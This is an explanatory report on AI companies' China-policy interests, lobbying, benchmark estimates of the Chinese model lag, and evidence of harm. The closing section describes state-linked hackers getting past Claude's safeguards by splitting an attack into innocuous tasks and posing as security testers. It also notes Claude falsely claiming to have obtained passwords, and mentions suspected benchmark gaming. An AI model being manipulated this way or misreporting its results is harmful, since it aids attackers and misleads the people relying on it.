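Nvidia's financial interest is the easiest to identify. According to its annual report, it earned about $17 billion, or 13% of its revenue, from China, including Hong Kong, in the financial year that ended in January 2025, and it opposes the controls that threaten this income. Fortune reported that Huang also has a business reason to defend open models, because OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, partly by building their own chips, and companies that run open models could become more important customers. Huang may also sincerely believe that controls are useless. Nvidia's conduct doesn't show whether it is acting on that belief or on its interest in sales, because both lead to the same policy.

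Microsoft fits nearly as well, since it earns money from hosting closed and open-weight models alike.

Andreessen Horowitz shows how an investor can profit from Chinese models without owning any part of a Chinese company. SpaceX bought Cursor, one of the firm's investments, which had built a coding agent on Kimi, and the payments company Stripe agreed to buy another, OpenRouter. The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza* reported that the two deals together were worth over $8 billion to the firm. But the firm had opposed regulation well before Kimi existed. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policy the main threat to startups and described startups as essential to American technological supremacy.

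Anthropic's position is harder to explain by financial interest. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by firms from China and other restricted regions. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, said it was the only frontier company to have gone that far. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times at the time that the decision would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Anthropic's revenue reached a pace of $65 billion a year in August 2026, more than seven times the pace at the end of 2025, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). That implies about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025, so Anthropic gave up perhaps 2% or 3% of its sales.

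The loss is real, but Anthropic can afford it, and the estimate of its size comes from Anthropic itself. Dropping the Chinese-owned customers also left fewer accounts that could be used to distil Claude, and Chhabra could cite the decision to senators as proof that Anthropic puts national security first. Even so, a company that cared only about this year's revenue would have kept those customers, as Anthropic's rivals did.

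Anthropic's opposition to a ban on Chinese models is stronger evidence against the purely commercial account, because a ban is the one of the four remedies that would most directly bring it new customers. Amodei may think that a ban would fail or would turn developers against Anthropic. Those reasons are partly commercial too, but one would not expect them from the table. Anthropic also has not simply said whatever would please the security establishment. Axios reported that the Pentagon blacklisted the company in February 2026 after a dispute over whether the armed forces could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

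OpenAI's signature on the July letter in favour of open weights also seems to go against its main business, which is selling closed models. Fortune suggested that OpenAI might fear a government that decides which models companies can release. Brockman had told Fortune's reporter that OpenAI worked "very closely with the government" before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Fortune's explanation is plausible, but OpenAI's sales of closed models would have explained a refusal to sign just as well. Since commercial interest could explain either choice, the signature is weak evidence that it motivated OpenAI.

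### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a technology investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, has accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they regulate. He says Anthropic frightens the government into adopting strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which then eliminate startups and open-source models. In August 2026, Gavin Baker, another investor, said on the podcast Sacks co-hosts that Amodei had predicted Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Sacks then repeated his accusation. Anthropic's communications chief called the story "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks noted that Amodei had not denied it personally, Kahn reported.

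Amodei answered the charge about regulation on X, writing that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much compute, but he thought open models solved only part of that problem, since they need compute too.

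The exemptions address the concern about small American developers well. They do much less for a startup that builds applications on Kimi K3, because a model that close to the frontier would probably still need testing. They also don't protect the open-weight developers with the strongest models, which are the most able to undercut Anthropic. A rule can therefore spare small firms and still leave Anthropic with fewer serious competitors. Whether it would do so depends on how strict the tests are and who runs them, which the two men barely discussed in their argument on X.

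Anthropic's record on state laws doesn't settle the matter either. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) criticised the company for opposing SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then endorsing SB 53, a much weaker one. Anthropic had objected to an early version of SB 1047. A company that wanted to hurt its rivals with compliance costs should have preferred the stricter bill, so the episode counts against Sacks's theory and fits better with Lansing's complaint that Anthropic supports regulation when it likes the terms. In 2026, however, Anthropic supported a stricter Massachusetts bill than OpenAI did.

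According to Zhou, Anthropic gave investors a different warning, that tighter regulation in the US and other Western countries might allow competitors elsewhere to innovate and grow faster. Sacks makes the same argument against Amodei's proposals. He says a licensing agency, which he calls "a DMV for AI", would create queues of models awaiting approval and "handicap the U.S. relative to China". Anthropic's warning makes it harder to claim that the company sees only benefits in regulation, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic expects to lose from it, because companies list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

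Kahn thought Sacks had offered a false choice between regulation and competition. He wrote that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison supports Amodei's general point, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. A rule that restaurants can bear might still drive companies out of a market with only a handful of serious competitors.

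The same suspicion should apply to Nvidia. In 2025, after Nvidia had campaigned against export controls, the White House reversed a ban on selling some advanced chips to China. Officials may have changed their minds on the merits, so the reversal doesn't prove capture. But a company that persuades the government to relax the rules on its own exports has also obtained rules that serve it, and Sacks's critics could describe Nvidia's success in the terms he uses for Anthropic.

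### Different expectations of AI

Companies may also disagree because their leaders expect AI to develop differently. If AI systems soon do most of the work of improving AI, a lead of a few months could quickly become impossible to close, and giving up some chip sales to protect it would be a small sacrifice. If AI instead spreads gradually through the economy, as earlier technologies did, a few months matter little, while lost customers and higher prices matter much more. Amodei argues from something like the first assumption, and Huang from the second.

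Anthropic has told investors much the same as it tells Washington. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company's central business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company also warned its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If Anthropic had invented this warning to win over regulators, it would be odd to repeat it to investors, although lawyers have their own reasons for including it. Mowshowitz, who takes these dangers very seriously, complained that the company mentioned them only briefly and was playing them down to look like a normal business.

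The founders also have the power to act on their beliefs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that carries no right to profits but gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal structure makes it easier for Anthropic to give up revenue for a cause, but doesn't oblige it to.

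The companies don't divide neatly by what they expect from AI either. Axios reported that more than 1,100 AI employees, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed a petition in July asking the government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. Anthropic also joined it. Many people at OpenAI and Google evidently share Anthropic's worry about speed, even though their employers signed the open-weights letter and differ from Anthropic on open models.

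Sacks described the disagreement more accurately when he wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while his own side considers it "too powerful to centralize". Both men assume that the technology will be powerful, but they differ over whether it is more dangerous in the hands of a few companies and governments or in everyone's. A forecast of AI progress cannot answer that question alone. Beliefs and business interests are also hard to separate because people choose work that fits their beliefs. Someone convinced that AI will transform the world is more likely to start a company like Anthropic, and will then profit if customers and governments agree.

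### Lobbying

US law requires organisations that lobby the federal government to report their spending every quarter. They give one total and list the subjects they worked on, but they don't divide the money among those subjects, so the reports rarely show how much a company spent on lobbying about China. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta's list included children's online safety, AI regulation and chip exports, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Anthropic's list for the second quarter included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Bloomberg Government found Nvidia lobbying on "international trade in the semiconductor industry", a vaguer description that could cover China, tariffs or both.

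| Company | Lobbying in one quarter | Political money from the company or its leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million (July–September 2026) | Tens of millions of dollars pledged to each of two groups active in state politics |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million (April–June 2026) | $750,000 for Trump's inauguration |
| Anthropic | Nearly $2 million (April–June 2026) | $20 million to Public First Action and a later donation; $1 million from Amodei to a related fund |
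| Nvidia | About $1.25 million (April–June 2026) | $1 million for Trump's inauguration |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million (April–June 2026) | Brockman backs Leading the Future and gave $26 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump fund |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $790,000 (April–June 2025) | Backs Leading the Future |

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports Meta's figure, and Axios (2025) reports Andreessen Horowitz's. The venture firm's filing also covered digital assets, so not all of that small sum was for AI. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reported the inauguration gifts and Meta's pledges.

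POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. That total is not comparable with the table because POGO counted differently. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains that a company's own figure should already include what it paid outside firms, so adding the firms' reports counts some of the money twice.

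The AI companies spent little on lobbying at first. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. In the first half of 2026 it spent $3.53 million and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Nvidia's spending grew sevenfold in 2025, to $4.9 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That year the government first restricted and then reopened some of Nvidia's sales to China, so China is a likely reason for the increase, though Nvidia had other reasons to lobby.

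These sums are tiny for the companies involved. Anthropic spent about 0.02% of its revenue on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, when that revenue was more than $11.5 billion. Meta spent three times as much as Anthropic and has said less about Chinese AI. The ranking in the table mostly reflects how many issues a company has before the government, so it doesn't measure concern about China.

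### Political funds

Larger amounts go into elections and advertising. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a fund that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but cannot give it to candidates. Bellan (2026) reported in the TechCrunch article *Anthropic-funded group backs candidate attacked by rival AI super PAC* that the group had more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. The group supports light federal regulation in place of state laws.

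Public First Action campaigns for stronger safeguards and had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). In February, Anthropic announced its first donation, of $20 million, and listed "smart export controls on AI chips" among the group's priorities. With a later donation, Anthropic called for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and for measures against distillation. In May, Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to Public First, a related super PAC, according to election filings cited in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

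Some of this money has paid for advertising about China. The Spokesman-Review reported that a super PAC affiliated with Public First Action planned ads for Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, that would promote his support for keeping AI chips from China. The group did not say how much the ads would cost. Anthropic was the only donor whose contribution the group had disclosed at that point, which makes this one of the few cases where an AI company's money can be linked fairly directly to a China policy.

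The other side has also campaigned on the threat from China. Leading the Future has a nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, citing WIRED, described a campaign linked to the group that paid social media influencers to promote American AI and warn that Chinese progress endangered jobs, privacy and national security. Build American AI still had about $50 million in August 2026 and was turning to advertisements in favour of data centres, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

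Andreessen Horowitz helps finance a political network that has paid for warnings about Chinese AI, while it earns money from startups that use Chinese models and opposes restrictions on those models. The two positions are compatible if the warnings are meant to discourage regulation of American developers rather than to stop people from downloading Chinese models such as Kimi. Because the nonprofit keeps its donors secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the firm's money paid for the influencers.

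## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Testers who compared the best Chinese and American models in 2026 consistently put the American ones ahead, but their estimates of the lag range from about two months to about eight. Some of that spread reflects real variation in the gap, since Chinese models improved during the year and are closer at some tasks than others. Much of the rest comes from how the testers chose their tasks and converted scores into months.

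### How test scores become months

Testers choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks such as maths problems, faulty software to repair or simulated networks to break into. They then combine the results on one scale. A simple average can mislead, because few models are run on every benchmark, and a model run only on the easier ones would look better than it is.

The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model has an ability, θ, and a task has a difficulty, δ. The model's chance p of succeeding at the task depends only on the difference between them:

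p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model two units above it succeeds 88% of the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. Because this method estimates difficulty separately from ability, it can compare models that took partly different tests.

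CAISI sets the resulting scale so that each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high, so if DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

Testers estimate the lag by finding when an American model first scored as high as the Chinese model. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, released in August 2025, so it estimated the lag at about eight months.

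Another way to estimate the lag is to divide the gap in points by the number of points the American frontier gains each year. Suppose the frontier gains 14 points a year on some index and a Chinese model is 7 points behind. The lag is then six months. If the frontier moves twice as fast, at 28 points a year, the same 7 points are a lag of three months. So if American progress speeds up while the lag stays at six months, the gap in ability has grown.

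Looking back for a matching model also gives an imprecise lag, because the frontier advances in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on a merged index published by the research group Epoch AI (2026). That falls between the scores of GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Matching K2.6 to GPT-5 gives a lag of eight months, and matching it to Gemini 3 Pro gives five. Epoch's margin of error for K2.6, from 148.4 to 159.3, includes both models' scores.

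### General ability

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and gave each field equal weight. The gap to GPT-5.5 was tiny on some and very large on others, as six of the nine show.

| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School maths competition | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 74% | 81% |
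| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32% (estimated from a sample) | 71% |

The ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench tasks are not public, so developers can't easily train a model on them. Training on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, can raise a model's score without making it much better at other work. Nearly every strong model passes the maths tests, so those tests can't show how far apart two strong models are.

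DeepSeek's technical report featured tests on which V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both only about two months older. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. But outsiders cannot check the PortBench scores, because CAISI built that test and keeps it private.

Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag for another Chinese model. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in December 2025. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Two models are too few to show that China was catching up, especially since the dates of American releases can shift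 such estimates by months.

Epoch AI estimated a smaller gap than CAISI did the same spring. It found that the best open-weight models since January 2026 had trailed closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on its index. In October 2025, it had estimated three months and about 7 points. The points in the two estimates aren't comparable, because Epoch has evidently recalculated the scale. In 2025 it said 7 points was similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but its 2026 table puts those models less than 3 points apart.

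Comparisons over several years are harder still, because old tests become too easy. The research firm SemiAnalysis therefore uses different tests for each period and sets the best score in each period to 100. On that measure, DeepSeek V3 had nearly matched GPT-4o by December 2024, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5.

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka made the most recent general estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), using an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

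Raschka's three-month lag, or 93 days, includes the 29 days after Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, when the lag was 64 days. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, recorded that Moonshot had begun selling access on 23 October, when the lag was 52 days. A startup paying Moonshot for access would care about the 52-day lag, while an official asking how far behind the best open-weight model is today would want the 93-day figure.

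Raschka also calculated the lag at release for earlier models. It was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, so the gap may be narrowing, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in 2024. Jamie Dborin of the startup Doubleword had predicted from the trend on a related index that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026 (Dborin, in *Prediction*), but on that day Raschka found a lag of 93 days.

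### Cybersecurity

Testers have studied hacking more closely than most skills because it bears directly on the debate over whether open weights help attackers or defenders. They can also measure it fairly objectively, since an attack on a test system either works or doesn't.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. It gave each model 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older.

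GLM-5.2 did worse in The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, than on the short tasks. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI gave this result less weight because it had fewer simulations than short tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older on the short tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was new.

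The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot released the model's weights, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets the flawed version of the software and the fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

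ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so those percentages don't show how far apart the models are on the most serious result, arbitrary code execution, in which attackers can run whatever they like on the target machine. Kimi K3 never achieved it for any of the 41 flaws, while the best models managed it for 20 on average. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes called Kimi K3 "significantly below" the frontier but did not estimate the gap in months. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their overall cyber score for it came from ExploitBench alone.

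Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did better. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known flaws, just ahead of the 83.8% scored by Claude Mythos 5, a leading American model. Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.3 was well behind at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Mythos 5.

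*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October) used Epoch AI's merged index of cyber tests and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In Epoch's newsletter that month, *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote that those closed models were from "6-7 months ago". If they were counting back from October, the lag would have been about four to five months when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August.

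UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October, matched Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, and neither model completed the hardest. Maier (2026) noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights. Its cyber scores may therefore understate how close it is to American models in other fields.

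| Tester | Date | Chinese or open-weight model | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
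| UK AISI and CAISI | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Cyber | No figure in months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tasks probably matters most. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found open models eight to ten months behind on private tests but only four to six on public ones. That difference could explain most of the gap between CAISI's estimate of eight months and Epoch's estimate of four. For a startup that wants help with routine code, open models may perform as well as their public scores suggest, but a company with unusual problems should give more weight to the private tests.

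The gap also seems to be wider on long tasks and unfamiliar kinds of task. Open-weight models were about seven months behind at reasoning from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *What comes next with open models*, from the newsletter Interconnects, says that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind the best closed ones.

Scores also depend on how much effort testers put into prompting. For its maths tests, CAISI gave models a prompt recommended by Z.ai. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without it, so a tester who didn't know about the prompt would have underrated GLM-5.2.

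Testers also limit how many tokens a model can use on a task, so models that think at length are more likely to run out before they finish. UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, but the price of those tokens varies by model. At the developers' list prices, one such attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Claude.

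Raschka pointed out that American developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before launching it, the lag behind Anthropic's private work would be two months longer. Chinese developers also finish models before releasing them, which offsets part of this difference. A stronger unreleased model widens the gap in points, but it lengthens the lag only if an American developer privately reached the Chinese model's score earlier than public releases show.

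CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, whereas UK AISI, Epoch AI and Raschka compare open-weight models with closed ones. In 2026 the two kinds of comparison had similar results because the best open-weight models were Chinese. The leading American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Some Chinese models are closed, including several of Alibaba's, but in Epoch's spring table none of them scored higher than Kimi K2.6. None of these estimates would reveal a model that a Chinese company had trained in secret for the army, the case that worries Amodei most.

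### Whether official tests underrate open-weight models

Some people who use Chinese models for security work think official evaluations underrate those models. They argue that testers give every model similar tools, while an experienced user would adapt the tools to the model, and that models such as Kimi K3 run out of tokens before reaching their full performance.

UK AISI partly agrees, writing that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do because it had not tuned anything for them. Attackers can tune a model whose weights they hold and try again after a failure. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one attempt out of ten. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but a rate based on a single success is very uncertain.

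The objection about the token limit is overstated, at least for GLM-5.2. When UK AISI ran its full set of 96 short tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same American models as before. In the simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so more tokens might not have helped much. Kimi K3 may be different, but UK AISI did not report the same check for it.

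In their official tests, CAISI and UK AISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Ordinary customers get versions that refuse many hacking requests. The tests therefore compare ability fairly, but they overstate the American models' practical lead for customers whose requests a closed model refuses, as Hugging Face found when it tried to analyse its attack logs.

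The opposite objection is that Chinese models are worse than their test scores suggest. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had a brittleness that "smells to me like 'benchmaxxing'", meaning that the company may have tuned it to do well on popular benchmarks (Clark, in *Import AI 465*). Clark works for a competitor and was giving his impression rather than test results. His suspicion fits the larger gaps that CAISI found on private tests, though those results were for models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, not Moonshot.

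### Which estimates each side uses

People at Anthropic cite the government institutes' findings. Clark used UK AISI's figure of four to seven months as evidence that powerful AI is spreading beyond anyone's control. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like Claude Mythos Preview "have now arrived", five months after the company announced Mythos Preview. They cited CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The five months are the time until another model could build complete attacks on its own, which is a lower bar than building them as often as the best American model.

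Chinese developers prefer their own tests, which show shorter lags. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was roughly level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and Willison reported some independent support. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' main index, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58. Mozilla, which makes the open-source Firefox browser, said in a September report that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

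Nvidia and the startups have relied less on such figures in public. Their arguments don't depend on the exact lag, because a model several months behind the frontier can still be good enough for most of a startup's work.

Companies can also use a short lag to argue for different policies. Anthropic can cite it to show that dangerous abilities spread quickly, and Nvidia can cite it to argue that export controls have achieved little. A long lag would help Anthropic argue that the controls work, but it would also make China's progress look less urgent.

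The size of the gap matters a great deal for Amodei's warning about military superiority, but his warning about misuse depends more on how capable the open-weight models are. UK AISI made this distinction in December, when it found that the gap had barely changed but that anyone could now download a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos 5 had been in June.

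## What harm from Chinese AI has been shown

A capable model does harm only when someone misuses it or it fails the people who rely on it. Testers and investigators have demonstrated some harms from Chinese AI by observing or measuring them directly. Other harms are plausible, because documents or experiments suggest that they could happen or that someone wants them to. A few are only asserted, because the people alleging them have published no evidence that others can check.

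### Military and police use

Units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) post many of their requests for bids online. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, drew on thousands of procurement documents about AI. Both work at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology. One unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system to translate text, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a simulated network for practising hacking, that could use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack". Another request was for a DeepSeek model for propaganda and "psychological attack".

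A request shows what a unit hoped to buy, but not whether it received the system or whether the system worked. McFaul and Bresnick accept that they cannot judge from these documents how widely the PLA uses AI. Contracts are better evidence, but the 2,857 notices CSET collected of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024 cover every kind of AI, and the period ended just before DeepSeek released R1. The security company Recorded Future (2025) found a Chinese defence contractor that claimed to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for analysing public information, though contractors have reason to advertise such sales.

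The number of known requests is small. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025), but it could not authenticate all of them (IBTimes UK). Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of requests in six months on a site that posts around 25,000 notices a day, or more than four million in that time. The PLA presumably keeps its most sensitive purchases off public websites, so the low count is weak evidence that it rarely uses these models.

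Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Some, in papers described by Cheung and Lau, recommend it for drones because it needs little computing power. One paper put its size at an eighth of GPT-4's, although OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. Experts at an army academy warned that R1 was too large for small drones, and that the "more compact" V3 reasoned less well and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. R1 and V3 have the same number of parameters, so the comparison is hard to trust. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded in a 2026 report that Chinese models were good enough to help with intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that energy use and slow responses had so far prevented wide deployment. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) published a translation of the report.

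In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. They reported that people linked to a military cyber-intelligence unit had visited Z.ai's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). It is unclear what the visitors discussed. They may have been ordinary customers, since the PLA has also looked into using Chinese models to write software and medical records.

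These documents show that the PLA wants Chinese models and is experimenting with them. The models could plausibly make the PLA more effective, but none of the documents describes an operation in which one did. Amodei's warning of permanent military superiority is a forecast that procurement records from 2025 can neither confirm nor refute. The PLA can also use American open-weight models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA had adapted Meta's Llama for intelligence work.

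Police use is at a similar stage. Cheung and Lau cite Chinese articles about using DeepSeek to analyse faces, vehicles and crowds in surveillance video, and about trials in which police use it to combine case data and draft incident reports. They add that most of these projects are pilots and that police mainly use DeepSeek for paperwork. They support the claim about paperwork with a 2024 book, which predates R1 and so cannot be good evidence of how police use DeepSeek. China built its surveillance system without these models. To show that the models have made repression worse, researchers would have to find something the police have done with them that they could not have done with older tools.

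### Espionage with an American model

The best-known case of Chinese hackers using AI involved Claude. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers broke into a few of them. They got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign.

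Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses and malware signatures, that companies usually share after an attack. Without them, outsiders could not check who the attackers were or look for the same group on their own networks. Anthropic also corrected its description of the attack's speed, from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic itself reported that the hackers relied mostly on ordinary, freely available tools, and that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

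Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious research to scare people into regulating open-source AI out of existence. His accusation doesn't fit this case well, because the hackers used a closed model and the incident embarrassed the company that sells it.

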